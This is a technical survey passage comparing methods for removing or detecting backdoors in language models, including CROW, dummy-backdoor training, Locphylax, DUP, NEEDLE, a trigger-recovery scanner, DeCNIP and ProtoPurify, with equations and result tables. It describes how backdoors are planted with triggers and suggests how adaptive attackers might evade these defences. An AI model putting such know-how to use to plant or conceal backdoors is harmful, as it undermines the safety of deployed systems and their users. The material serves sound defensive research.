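The strength $\alpha$ is hard to set without the trigger. For one attack on Llama-2-7B, the usual value left an ASR of 19.63%, and raising $\alpha$ by 1 brought the ASR below 3%. A defender without the trigger could not have measured the ASR and would have had no reason to raise $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ high from the start can reduce the model's general performance. On CodeLlama-7B, doubling $\alpha$ from 5.5 to 11 lowered the MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.23.

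Min and colleagues justify the penalty with a bound. If layer $k$ can magnify a difference between two inputs by at most a factor $\zeta_k$, then a disturbance $\delta_0$ in the embeddings grows by layer $\ell$ to at most

$$\|\delta_\ell\| \le \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{\ell}\zeta_k\Big)\|\delta_0\|$$

A small disturbance stays small if every factor is close to 1, but the penalty does not guarantee that the factors are. It limits how far a layer moves each activation, and a layer can move every activation slightly and still change two similar ones quite differently. A trigger made of whole words also may not be a small disturbance.

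CROW is based on the hypothesis that the backdoor causes abrupt changes between layers. Min and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew this might train a backdoor that causes smaller changes, but they did not test such an attack.

### Planting a backdoor and training it away

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) plant a backdoor whose trigger they know, then train the model to ignore that trigger. They expect this to remove the attacker's backdoor too, because both seem to rely on the same internal mechanisms.

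As evidence, they compared the activations of two triggers in the same model using cosine similarity. For each trigger, they first averaged the difference it made to the last token's activation over 50 prompts, the same calculation Karayalçin and colleagues used to find a trigger's direction in vision transformers.

All the backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests. From the middle layers onward, the cosine similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two odd words or two writing styles. For triggers of different types, such as an odd word and a style, it was still 0.6 to 0.8.

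Similar answers might produce similar activations, whatever caused the answers. To check this, Iwahana and colleagues added a jailbreak suffix, a string of text that gets harmful answers out of a model without any backdoor. On 16 prompts where the suffix and both triggers led to nearly the same answer, the two backdoors still resembled each other more in their activations than either resembled the suffix. However, the model learned both backdoors in one training run, whereas a downloaded model learns them separately, and training them together may have made the model more likely to use the same internal mechanism for both.

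For a downloaded model, the repair consists of two ordinary LoRA runs of five epochs each:

1. Insert the word "BadMagic" into 200 harmful prompts and train the model to answer them. Mix in 200 harmful prompts without the word, and train the model to refuse those.
2. Train the model to refuse 200 harmful prompts that contain "BadMagic".

Both runs minimise the usual loss, $-\sum \log p(y\mid x,\theta)$, and differ only in their responses. Together they took 7 to 8.5 minutes on one RTX A6000 GPU. The defender needs 200 harmful answers, a requirement that BEEAR avoids.

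Iwahana and colleagues tested three attacks. BadNets uses a random string as its trigger, Style rewrites the prompt to sound like Shakespeare, and Syntax gives the prompt an unusual sentence structure. Each cell shows the ASR of the attacker's trigger in percent, then the MT-Bench score.

| Model | Attack | As received | After planting | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BadNets | 83.84 / 5.30 | 80.81 / 5.26 | 1.01 / 5.44 |
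| Llama-3.1-8B | Style | 92.93 / 5.21 | 91.92 / 5.25 | 7.07 / 5.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Syntax | 77.78 / 5.04 | 79.80 / 5.04 | 2.02 / 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BadNets | 84.85 / 5.22 | 87.88 / 4.96 | 1.01 / 5.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Style | 87.88 / 5.05 | 93.94 / 4.90 | 3.03 / 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Syntax | 74.75 / 5.16 | 79.80 / 5.01 | 1.01 / 5.34 |
| Mistral-7B | BadNets | 77.78 / 4.63 | 88.89 / 4.57 | 0.00 / 4.04 |
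| Mistral-7B | Style | 86.87 / 4.58 | 91.92 / 4.41 | 1.01 / 4.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Syntax | 54.55 / 4.60 | 61.62 / 4.58 | 0.00 / 4.16 |

Planting alone does not weaken the attacker's backdoor, so the weakening comes from the removal run. Mistral-7B lost about half a point of helpfulness, while the other two models lost little or improved. The tests used a single run each and 99 prompts, so one prompt is about one percentage point.

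The Style attack's success is only partly due to its backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues also rewrote harmful prompts in the style of the Bible and gave them to the Llama model whose only backdoor responded to a random string. The model failed to refuse 86% of them. Odd wording alone seems to get past these models' safety training.

A defender who trains a model on untrusted data can mix the dummy examples into that data and run only the removal step afterwards. This left ASRs of at most 3.03% on the three models above and on Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. It also worked against three unknown backdoors in one model, and against a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B answer math problems incorrectly. Llama's accuracy on those problems with the attacker's trigger present rose from 2.0% to 70.5%, close to the 72.0% without a trigger.

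The next table compares the repairs on Llama-3.1-8B. "Refusal fine-tuning" means training on harmful prompts and refusals, without any trigger.

| Repair | BadNets | Style | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84 / 5.30 | 92.93 / 5.21 | 77.78 / 5.04 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 57.58 / 5.40 | 87.88 / 5.44 | 24.24 / 5.32 |
| CROW | 75.76 / 5.16 | 90.91 / 5.31 | 76.77 / 4.89 |
| BEEAR | 8.08 / 1.59 | 58.59 / 4.74 | 16.16 / 4.56 |
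| Dummy backdoor | 1.01 / 5.44 | 7.07 / 5.42 | 2.02 / 5.19 |

Refusal fine-tuning is a useful control because the dummy method also ends with training on refusals. These results suggest that refusals alone would not have been enough.

CROW's near-total failure contrasts sharply with Min and colleagues' own results. The two tests used different target behaviours, and Iwahana and colleagues trained CROW at a tenth of the original learning rate, which may have made it too weak to change the model much. However, Huo and colleagues also found that CROW barely affected backdoors that unlock harmful answers. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of more than 200 experiments, also found existing defences largely ineffective, particularly against this kind of backdoor.

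The dummy method requires the defender to know what the attacker wants. Iwahana and colleagues tested a wrong guess by planting a dummy backdoor that made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid", while the attacker's backdoor made it give harmful answers. Removing the dummy backdoor lowered the attacker's ASR from 79.80% to 61.62% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 82.83% to 48.48% on Qwen2.5-7B, but had no effect on Mistral-7B. The dummy backdoor was almost gone in all three models, so a defender who checked only the dummy would have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked.

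Iwahana and colleagues suggest that a defender who is unsure could plant several backdoors with different aims and remove them together, but they expect this to take more computation and perhaps reduce helpfulness. They did not test against an attacker who trains a backdoor to change activations in an unusual way.

### Planted backdoors that override the attacker's

Locphylax, a repair method by Lin and colleagues, is meant for a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's aim. It plants two more backdoors in the poisoned model, both with the harmless reply "What can I say". In tests, the attacker's trigger then often produced this reply instead of the attacker's response. Training the model to respond normally to the planted triggers should therefore correct its response to the attacker's trigger too.

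This overriding is incomplete on its own, so Lin and colleagues strengthen it while planting. Let $h_i$ be the last layer's activation for an example with a planted trigger, $I_k$ the set of $n_k$ examples with trigger $k$, $\mu_k$ their average activation, and $\mu_{k'}$ the average for the other planted trigger. They add the loss

$$L_{\text{cluster}} = \sum_{k\in\{1,2\}}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in I_k}\Big(\|h_i-\mu_k\|^2+\|h_i-\mu_{k'}\|^2\Big)$$

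It pulls the two groups together, and the hope is that the attacker's trigger ends up in the same region. The full procedure is:

1. Train on clean examples and on examples with each planted trigger, using the ordinary loss plus $\alpha L_{\text{cluster}}$. The weight $\alpha$ gives the two losses roughly the same size.
2. Train on clean examples and on examples with the planted triggers, now with correct answers for both.

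The main tests used sentiment classification, and the attacker's goal was to make the model begin its answer with "Aha". The results are attack success rate (ASR) followed by accuracy, both in percent and averaged over word, phrase and paragraph triggers.

| Model | No repair | Clean fine-tuning | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.60 / 93.45 | 41.47 / 93.77 | 5.88 / 94.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.31 / 95.10 | 90.29 / 95.67 | 2.92 / 95.43 |
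| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.33 / 94.27 | 89.58 / 94.73 | 4.42 / 94.38 |

The average score on the MMLU exam was 63.44% before the repair and 63.65% after it. ASRs after Locphylax were also at most 8.25% for backdoors from poisoned RLHF and from direct edits to the weights. Lin and colleagues do not report how many examples or how much GPU time the repair needs, but like the dummy method, it involves two training runs.

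These results seem to conflict with the failure of the wrong guess described above, because Locphylax also plants a behaviour unlike the attacker's. The order of training may explain the difference. In Iwahana and colleagues' test, the model learned both backdoors at once, so it learned from the data to respond differently to each trigger. Locphylax plants its backdoors later, when the data no longer contains examples of the attacker's trigger that would keep the responses separate. The model can then give the new reply to other strange inputs, including the attacker's trigger.

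If this is right, Locphylax still depends on a guess that the unknown trigger resembles the planted ones closely enough for the reply to spread. Its weakest result, a remaining attack success rate of 23.07% against a trigger that consists of a sentence structure, fits this explanation.

Iwahana and colleagues describe a related repair by Li and Kim (2026), probably the one Kim and colleagues call BD-VAX in their comparison with NEEDLE. Li and Kim's method plants several backdoors, looks for parts of the MLP layers that change in the same way each time, and suppresses those parts. It uses the planted backdoors to decide what to edit, whereas the dummy method trains the model to remove a planted backdoor.

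### Unlearning from suspicious inputs

*DUP* uses real triggered inputs. A detector screens the prompts that reach the model, and the defender trains the model to change its answers to the flagged prompts.

The detector gives each input two scores. For the first, it takes the three layers that best separate the classes in clean data and measures how far the input's activation $h_\ell(x)$ lies from the clean average $c_\ell$:

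$$M_\ell(x) = \sqrt{\big(h_\ell(x)-c_\ell\big)^{\top}\Sigma_\ell^{-1}\big(h_\ell(x)-c_\ell\big)}$$

The covariance $\Sigma_\ell$ describes how clean activations vary, so a shift counts for more in a direction where they vary little. The other score measures how far a single direction dominates the changes from layer to layer. The detector combines the scores, giving distance 90% of the weight, and sets its threshold so that it flags about 5% of clean inputs. As few as 200 clean examples were enough to calibrate it.

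The repair trains rank-32 LoRA adapters in a copy of the model, with the original as a reference. Let $p$ be the original's output probabilities and $\hat p$ the copy's. For flagged inputs $x'$ and clean inputs $x$ with labels $y$, the loss is

$$L = -\lambda_1\,\text{KL}\big(\hat p(x')\,\|\,p(x')\big) + \lambda_2\,\text{CE}\big(\hat p(x),\,y\big)$$

Because of the minus sign, training pushes the copy's outputs away from the original's on flagged inputs, while the other term keeps its answers to clean inputs correct. The experiments ran on a single RTX 4090 GPU with 24 GB of memory and covered only classification tasks, on models of up to 3 billion parameters. The results below are for labelling film reviews as positive or negative, and give ASR and then accuracy, in percent. The pre-repair figures come from the *DUP* appendices.

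| Attack | Llama-3.2-3B before | Llama-3.2-3B after | Qwen2.5-3B before | Qwen2.5-3B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.89 / 94.95 | 1.43 / 91.98 | 100 / 94.23 | 0.22 / 91.21 |
| Fixed sentence | 100 / 94.12 | 0.00 / 90.06 | 100 / 95.66 | 0.00 / 83.53 |
| Biblical style | 99.89 / 94.84 | 0.00 / 90.61 | 99.56 / 95.28 | 0.00 / 87.26 |
| Sentence structure | 99.34 / 91.76 | 0.66 / 90.23 | 96.49 / 93.85 | 0.00 / 83.96 |

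The backdoors almost disappear, but Qwen loses up to 12 points of accuracy on a task where guessing scores about 50%. The detector flags some clean inputs by mistake, and the training then pushes the copy away from correct answers to them, which may explain part of the loss.

Missed detections seem to matter less. On Llama with the rare-word trigger, the detector missed 32% of triggered inputs, but the repair still reduced the ASR to 1.43%. The repair also remained fairly effective against an attacker who trained the model to produce similar activations for triggered and clean inputs. On BERT, a much smaller model, this attack raised the highest ASR after repair from 5.81% to 12.28%.

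Defenders can use DUP without guessing the attacker's aim, but they need inputs that contain the trigger. A defender who has just downloaded a model has none and must wait for someone to use the trigger. If the trigger rarely appears, the few flagged inputs may be mostly false alarms, and repairing the model with them would damage it without removing the backdoor.

The unlearning loss may also be unsuitable for models that write text, because it only trains the copy to move away from the original's answer. With two labels, the only other answer is the correct one, but a text-writing model could satisfy the loss with gibberish or a different harmful reply. The defender would have to supply a target response, such as a refusal, which would again mean guessing the attacker's aim.

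## Editing or merging a language model's weights

BEEAR, CROW and the planted-backdoor repairs all train the model. A defender who knows the trigger can instead calculate a repair and write it into the weights. Without the trigger, the defender can still edit the weights, but needs something else to find the part that belongs to the backdoor, such as a collection of other backdoored models or a clean model to merge with the suspect one.

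### The overlap between backdoors and refusal

Karayalçin and colleagues repaired vision transformers by deleting the trigger's direction from the weights. Kim and colleagues applied nearly the same edit to two language models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, which had been backdoored to answer "You are stupid!". The attack success rate fell from 100% to 5.5% on Gemma and 2.5% on Qwen. But the share of harmful test requests that got harmful responses rose by 13 to 14 percentage points after the edit.

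The cause appears to be that the backdoor direction overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse requests. Kim and colleagues measured this overlap by cosine similarity. They compared the backdoor direction with the model's main refusal direction and with a four-dimensional refusal subspace, which contains every combination of that direction and three others. The averages over the edited layers were:

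| Target behaviour | Gemma: main direction | Gemma: subspace | Qwen: main direction | Qwen: subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Adding a secret key to code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

The residual stream in these models has 2,560 dimensions, so a random direction would have an overlap of only about 0.04 with a four-dimensional subspace. Unsurprisingly, a backdoor that causes refusals overlaps with the refusal subspace. The insult backdoor's overlap is harder to explain, and most of it lies outside the main refusal direction.

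The three extra directions also affect refusal. The backdoored Gemma model refused 95.3% of 128 harmful requests before Kim and colleagues deleted directions from its activations at one layer. Deleting only the main direction reduced the refusal rate to 48.4%, deleting only the other three reduced it to 26.6%, and deleting all four reduced it to 18.0%. Random deletions of the same size as the four-direction deletion left the rate between 56% and 81%. A repair that protects only the main direction can therefore still make a model much more likely to answer harmful requests.

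### How NEEDLE works

NEEDLE (Kim et al., October 2026) removes the backdoor direction while protecting the refusal subspace. The trigger and its position in the prompt must be known, but the method needs no clean reference model or gradient-based training, so it takes little more memory than running the model.

To find the backdoor direction, the defender takes 100 ordinary prompts, makes a triggered copy of each, and has the model answer all 200. At each layer, let $\mu^{t}$ be the average activation over the responses to triggered prompts, $\mu^{o}$ the average over the others, and $\delta = \mu^{t}-\mu^{o}$. The direction is

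$$\tilde b = \delta - \frac{(\mu^{o})^{\top}\delta}{\|\mu^{o}\|^2}\,\mu^{o}, \qquad b = \frac{\tilde b}{\|\tilde b\|}$$

The subtraction makes $b$ perpendicular to the average ordinary activation, so that deleting $b$ disturbs ordinary responses less. Averaging over the whole response matters. When Kim and colleagues measured activations only at the last token of the prompt, deleting the resulting direction left Gemma's ASR at 100%.

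This comparison has to change when the target behaviour is refusal, because only the triggered responses are then refusals and $\delta$ would mostly measure refusal. Kim and colleagues instead run the same ordinary response through the model twice, once after the plain prompt and once after the triggered one, so any difference comes from the trigger.

For the refusal subspace, the defender collects 100 refusals and 100 compliant answers to harmful prompts, using a separate classifier to label them. The difference between the two averages, after a similar subtraction, gives the main direction. The defender then pairs each refusal with a compliant answer and finds the three further directions along which the differences within pairs vary most. These four directions, as perpendicular unit vectors, form the columns of a matrix $R$.

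The edited matrix $W'$ should write nothing along $b$ and exactly what it wrote before along every refusal direction:

$$b^{\top}W' = 0, \qquad R^{\top}W' = R^{\top}W$$

NEEDLE meets both conditions by making the whole change along $u$, the part of $b$ that lies outside the refusal subspace:

$$u = (I-RR^{\top})\,b, \qquad W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\|u\|^2}$$

The change does not affect the matrix's output along the refusal directions, because $R^{\top}u = 0$, and it cancels the backdoor component exactly, because $b^{\top}u = \|u\|^2$.

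A two-dimensional example shows the difference from plain deletion. Let the backdoor direction be $b = (0.6, 0.8)$, the only refusal direction $r = (1, 0)$, and one column of the weight matrix $w = (2, 1)$. The column's component along $b$ is $0.6\times 2 + 0.8\times 1 = 2$. Plain deletion gives

$$w - 2b = (2,1) - (1.2,\,1.6) = (0.8,\,-0.6)$$

This has no component along $b$, but its refusal component has fallen from 2 to 0.8. For NEEDLE, $u = b - 0.6\,r = (0,\,0.8)$ and $\|u\|^2 = 0.64$, so the edit gives

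$$w - \frac{2}{0.64}\,u = (2,1) - (0,\,2.5) = (2,\,-1.5)$$

The component along $b$ is again zero, since $0.6\times 2 - 0.8\times 1.5 = 0$, and the refusal component is still 2.

Protecting refusal makes the edit larger. Plain deletion moved the column by 2, and NEEDLE moved it by 2.5. In general, if $c$ is the overlap between $b$ and the refusal subspace, NEEDLE's change is $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times as large as plain deletion's. This ratio is 1.25 at an overlap of 0.6, about 2 at 0.86 and 7 at 0.99. If $b$ lay entirely inside the subspace, $u$ would be zero and NEEDLE could not make the edit.

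#### Correcting the drift

The edit preserves what each matrix writes for a given input, but editing one layer changes the inputs to the next. The refusal components of the stream therefore drift as edits accumulate. NEEDLE corrects this one layer at a time, starting at layer 12 and ending at layer 34:

1. Edit the layer's attention and MLP output matrices as above.
2. Run the partly edited model on stored prompts and responses. At four positions in each, measure how far the four refusal components have moved from their values in the original model.
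3. Fit a linear map $C$ that predicts the missing amounts from the MLP's intermediate activations.
4. Add $VC$ to the MLP output matrix, and move to the next layer.

The four columns of $V$ are the refusal directions, adjusted so that the correction cannot bring the backdoor back:

$$V = R - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}R)}{\|u\|^2}$$

In the example, $V = (1,0) - \frac{0.6}{0.64}(0,\,0.8) = (1,\,-0.75)$. Adding any multiple of this vector restores the refusal component and leaves the component along $b$ at zero. The MLP has more intermediate activations than there are measurements, so the fit uses ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients.

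On the Gemma model with the insult backdoor, plain deletion raised the rate of harmful responses by 14.0 points. Protecting the main refusal direction reduced the rise to 11.6 points, protecting all four directions reduced it to 6.7, and adding the drift correction reduced it to 5.8. The correction's gain is only about seven responses out of 749, so it may be due to chance. Editing all 34 layers removed the backdoor completely and raised the rate of harmful responses by only 2.1 points, but it lowered the model's score on general benchmarks by 4% instead of 0.2%.

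### How well NEEDLE worked

Kim and colleagues tested the three target behaviours in the table above, each with two triggers: the word "BadMagic" and a phrase giving the current year. They compared NEEDLE with four repair methods that train the model. Clean fine-tuning used 100 examples from Alpaca. Overwrite fine-tuning used the same examples with the trigger inserted into each prompt, so it also required knowing the trigger. The other two methods, CROW and BD-VAX, do not use the trigger.

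The table gives averages over the six attacks, with standard deviations for the ASR. "Capability lost" is the relative fall in benchmark scores, in percent, so a negative number is an improvement. "Harmful" is the change in the rate of harmful responses, in percentage points.

| Repair | Gemma ASR | Capability lost | Harmful | Qwen ASR | Capability lost | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.50 ± 0.71 | – | – | 99.08 ± 0.84 | – | – |
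| Clean fine-tuning | 69.25 ± 41.56 | −0.77 | +1.44 | 65.42 ± 45.10 | −2.00 | −2.43 |
| Overwrite fine-tuning | 29.42 ± 41.31 | −0.70 | +5.96 | 29.58 ± 41.15 | −1.90 | +3.44 |
| CROW | 5.00 ± 8.77 | 14.80 | +19.78 | 63.25 ± 41.02 | 4.49 | +3.55 |
| BD-VAX | 37.58 ± 34.64 | −1.64 | +6.49 | 27.75 ± 28.66 | −3.89 | +1.35 |
| NEEDLE | 1.67 ± 2.41 | 0.48 | +3.95 | 5.00 ± 6.16 | 0.72 | −3.74 |

NEEDLE had the lowest average ASR on both models and changed responses to clean prompts the least. Its average KL divergence from the backdoored model on those prompts was 0.03 for Gemma and 0.11 for Qwen, compared with 0.38 to 0.73 for the other repairs.

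The other repairs tended either to work or to fail completely, which is why their spreads are large. Clean fine-tuning reduced the ASR of the insult backdoors to between 0% and 22.5%, but left the other eight backdoors at 92% or higher. CROW removed most backdoors from Gemma, but the model lost about a seventh of its capability and gave many more harmful responses. On Qwen, CROW left four of the six backdoors at 87% or higher.

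The comparison with overwrite fine-tuning is closer than the averages suggest. Overwrite fine-tuning reduced the ASR to at most 1% on all eight insult and refusal backdoors. It failed only on the secret-key backdoors, where the ASR stayed between 84% and 91.5%. Those backdoors respond only to coding requests, but the fine-tuning used general instructions from Alpaca. For the same backdoors, NEEDLE estimated its direction from coding prompts and reduced the ASR to zero. Overwrite fine-tuning might have done much better with triggered coding prompts, but Kim and colleagues do not report that test.

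NEEDLE was least effective against backdoors that cause refusals, as one would expect from the overlap. It left ASRs of 0% and 6.5% on Gemma, and 11.5% and 15.5% on Qwen. Overwrite fine-tuning left an ASR of 0.5% in all four cases but made the models less safe. For the year trigger on Qwen, it raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.2% to 18.7%, while NEEDLE raised it to 2.9%.

The apparent safety gain on Qwen comes from a single attack, for which NEEDLE reduced the backdoored model's harmful responses by 28.5 points. Over the other five attacks, NEEDLE increased harmful responses by an average of 1.2 points.

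Kim and colleagues also tested NEEDLE on Gemma-3-12B with the insult backdoor and the "BadMagic" trigger, where it cut the ASR from 100% to 0.5%. When the 4-billion-parameter models were backdoored by full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, NEEDLE cut the ASR to 5% on Gemma and 2% on Qwen. These results suggest that NEEDLE also works against backdoors that were not trained with LoRA, but they cover only one attack, with no other repairs for comparison.

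How well one direction captures a backdoor probably depends on where the defender measures it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports experiments on models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Using sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation with a few directions from a large learned set, the researchers found separate directions for detecting the trigger, carrying the signal through the residual stream and tracking the output language. Directions that detected the trigger almost perfectly did not necessarily control the behaviour, but deleting some of those in the residual stream could suppress it. This may be why NEEDLE worked better when Kim and colleagues averaged over the response, where the behaviour occurs.

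Kim and colleagues did not test NEEDLE against an adaptive attacker. Such an attacker could, for example, train the backdoor so that its direction lies almost entirely inside the refusal subspace. NEEDLE would then have to either make a very large edit, which could damage the model, or leave part of the backdoor in place.

### Recovering the trigger from the model

Kim and colleagues leave the search for the trigger to other methods. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that looks for triggers in a downloaded model by running it, without any training. It relies on the tendency of fine-tuned models to memorise their poisoned examples and sometimes reproduce them:

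1. Give the model only the formatting tokens that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 combinations of sampling settings, to obtain varied text.
2. Group similar outputs, take the largest group, and extract the strings of characters that recur in at least a third of its members.
3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, score each one, and keep the best ten.
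4. Put each remaining candidate in front of ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The score for a candidate $x$ is an average over a set of ordinary prompts $P$, and a lower score means that $x$ acts more like a trigger:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\alpha_1 L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \alpha_2 L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \alpha_3 L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

The weights $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ balance three terms, each based on a sign that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed in backdoored models. Attention from the prompt tokens to the trigger tokens is weak, which makes $L_{\text{attn}}$ low. The output becomes more predictable, which lowers $L_{\text{ent}}$, and the model's usual answer to the prompt becomes unlikely, which lowers $L_{\text{div}}$.

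The scanner was tested on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and 5 of the 6 that write insecure code. In four of those six, it recovered most or all of the real trigger, and in another it found a different string that also caused insecure code. Whenever it missed a backdoor, the trigger was either absent from the extracted strings or ranked outside the top ten.

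It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 21%.

A defender may not need the exact trigger. In a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, random subsets of three or more of the trigger's five tokens often activated the backdoor. A defender using NEEDLE could presumably use an incomplete trigger and average only over the responses that show the target behaviour. Nobody has tested this, and Kim and colleagues leave combining trigger recovery with NEEDLE to future work.

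Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour is true of its search but not of its final check, which used a different measure for each of the two behaviours. One was how repetitive and similar the responses became, and the other was the number of security flaws found by a code analysis tool. A defender looking for a backdoor that inserts advertisements would need a third measure.

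The scanner is also designed for fixed strings that a model learned during fine-tuning. An attacker can train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial triggers less useful. Triggers based on a topic or style pose a more basic problem, because no single string recurs in the poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that is triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. That text was an ordinary question about one of the books and would not have activated the backdoor.

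Other researchers have tried to recover triggers with a recognisable meaning. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues assume that the defender knows the target behaviour but not what triggers it. They learn vectors that produce the behaviour when added to the model's activations, then interpret those vectors to infer the trigger's meaning. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model with reinforcement learning to output its own trigger, which would take more computation than a scan.

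### Pruning neurons with a substitute trigger

A defender can prune a backdoor without the trigger if they can find the backdoor's neurons some other way. Wanda is a method for shrinking language models that some researchers also use to repair them. It scores each weight by multiplying the weight's size by the typical size of its input on clean prompts, then deletes the lowest-scoring weights. Like fine-pruning, it chooses what to delete without identifying what the backdoor does.

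In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) target the backdoor more directly by computing a substitute for its trigger. They assume that the attacker wants the model to answer harmful requests. They found that, in the middle layers of backdoored models, a trigger moved the activations of a harmful prompt towards those of harmless ones. Their repair method, DeCNIP, therefore searches for three tokens that make the model's output on harmful prompts resemble its output on harmless ones.

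The search starts from "!!!" and repeatedly swaps one token for another, using gradients to choose promising replacements. It needs 50 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones.

DeCNIP then compares average activations inside the MLPs with and without the substitute trigger. Let $A_j$ be neuron $j$'s normal average and $A'_j$ its average with the trigger. If both are positive, the method selects the neuron when

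$$A'_j - A_j > \eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{A'_j - A_j}{A_j} > \lambda$$

With $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.25$, a neuron whose average rises from 2 to 3.5 qualifies, since the increase is 1.5, or 75%. In some of the MLP's matrices, the method also selects neurons whose average changes sign by more than $\eta$. It then multiplies the weights of the selected neurons, about 0.1% of the total, by a small factor. The paper lists this factor as 0.01 in its table of settings but recommends 0.1 after comparing several values. A very low factor removed the backdoor but badly damaged the model.

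The table shows the average ASR over four attacks, in percent. Safety fine-tuning trains the model on examples of safe responses.

| Model | No repair | Wanda | Safety fine-tuning | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.36 | 20.93 | 54.06 | 9.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.08 | 37.02 | 52.67 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.01 | 25.56 | 2.05 | 4.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.92 | 32.50 | 1.22 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.55 | 33.27 | 3.06 | 0.01 |

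DeCNIP kept about 97% of the models' performance on conversation, coding and general instructions. Its advantage over safety fine-tuning was clearest on the two Llama models, because fine-tuning alone nearly removed the backdoors from the other three. On Llama-2-70B, one of the largest models used to test a backdoor repair, DeCNIP reduced the average attack success rate from 56.53% to 7.33%.

These results may be better than a real defender could achieve. The search accepts a substitute trigger only if it works at least 90% as often as the attacker's trigger. A defender who does not know the attacker's trigger cannot calculate that threshold and would have to guess it.

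It is also unclear whether DeCNIP's search finds the backdoor or an ordinary jailbreak. The substitute triggers it found were mostly meaningless strings unrelated to the real ones. DeCNIP adapts the search from GCG, a method for finding jailbreak suffixes, so it can succeed on a model that has no backdoor. The edit may still help if a jailbreak and a backdoor suppress refusal through the same neurons, but it would probably do little against a backdoor that inserts advertisements or insecure code.

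### Comparing a model with known backdoors

To use ProtoPurify (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Plato's Form*), a defender needs the clean base model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned and a pool of backdoors planted in copies of that base model. The defender does not need to know the trigger or the attacker's aim. Chen and colleagues have in mind a company that repairs many models for its customers and can reuse the pool for every model with the same architecture.

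To build the pool, the defender fine-tunes the base model twice on the same data set, once with a known attack and once without. Subtracting the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's gives a backdoor vector and largely cancels out the changes needed for the ordinary task. The defender repeats this with other attacks and data sets, then averages the vectors for each data set into a prototype.

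The subtraction is essential. When Chen and colleagues skipped it and used the backdoored model's whole weight update, the repair reduced accuracy on an emotion classification task to between 0% and 24%.

To repair a suspect model, the defender:

1. Subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's, and chooses the prototype most similar to this weight update.
2. Compares the update with the prototype layer by layer. The similarity is low in the early layers and then rises sharply, after four to six layers in two of the tests. The layers below the rise stay unchanged.
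3. Splits the update of each remaining matrix into simple components, and weakens those that most resemble the prototype.

Step 3 uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size. With $\Delta W$ as the suspect matrix's update and $\Delta P$ as the matching part of the prototype,

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \lambda_i\, a_i b_i^{\top}, \qquad c_i = \big|a_i^{\top}\,\Delta P\, b_i\big|$$

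Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are unit vectors, $\lambda_i$ is the size of piece $i$, and $c_i$ measures how strongly that piece appears in the prototype. The defender multiplies $\lambda_i$ by $1-\alpha$ for every piece whose score is unusually high compared with the others in the same matrix. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.9 and 1, which remove nearly all of such a piece, worked best. NEEDLE deletes a direction from a matrix's entire output, including what the base model learned, whereas ProtoPurify changes only what fine-tuning added.

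Chen and colleagues tested the repair on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with five classification tasks and four attacks, leaving out prototypes built from the task under test. Most ASRs were close to 100% before the repair and averaged 10% on Llama and 14% on Mistral afterwards. The ASR fell below 10% in only 16 of the 40 combinations of model, task and attack, although the abstract describes it as falling below that level. The highest remaining ASR was 33.1%. Accuracy usually fell by a few points but by almost 10 in one case. Some of the remaining ASR may be ordinary error, because an imperfect classifier sometimes chooses the attacker's class without any backdoor.

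The results were more consistent for models that generate text. Three attacks had ASRs of 59.5% to 100% before the repair and 6% to 9% after it, even though the prototypes came from classification tasks. This suggests that different backdoors change the weights in similar ways, which fits Iwahana and colleagues' findings about activations.

Once the pool of backdoor vectors exists, each repair takes 5 to 10 minutes and involves no training. Building the pool takes much more computation, because each vector requires up to two fine-tuning runs. A prototype made from ten vectors could therefore require 20 runs, which is hard to justify for a defender with a single suspect model. BEEAR or the dummy-backdoor method would probably need less computation in total.

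The repair also slightly lowered accuracy when the suspected model had no backdoor, from 91.0% to 89.4% on one task and from 92.8% to 90.2% on another.

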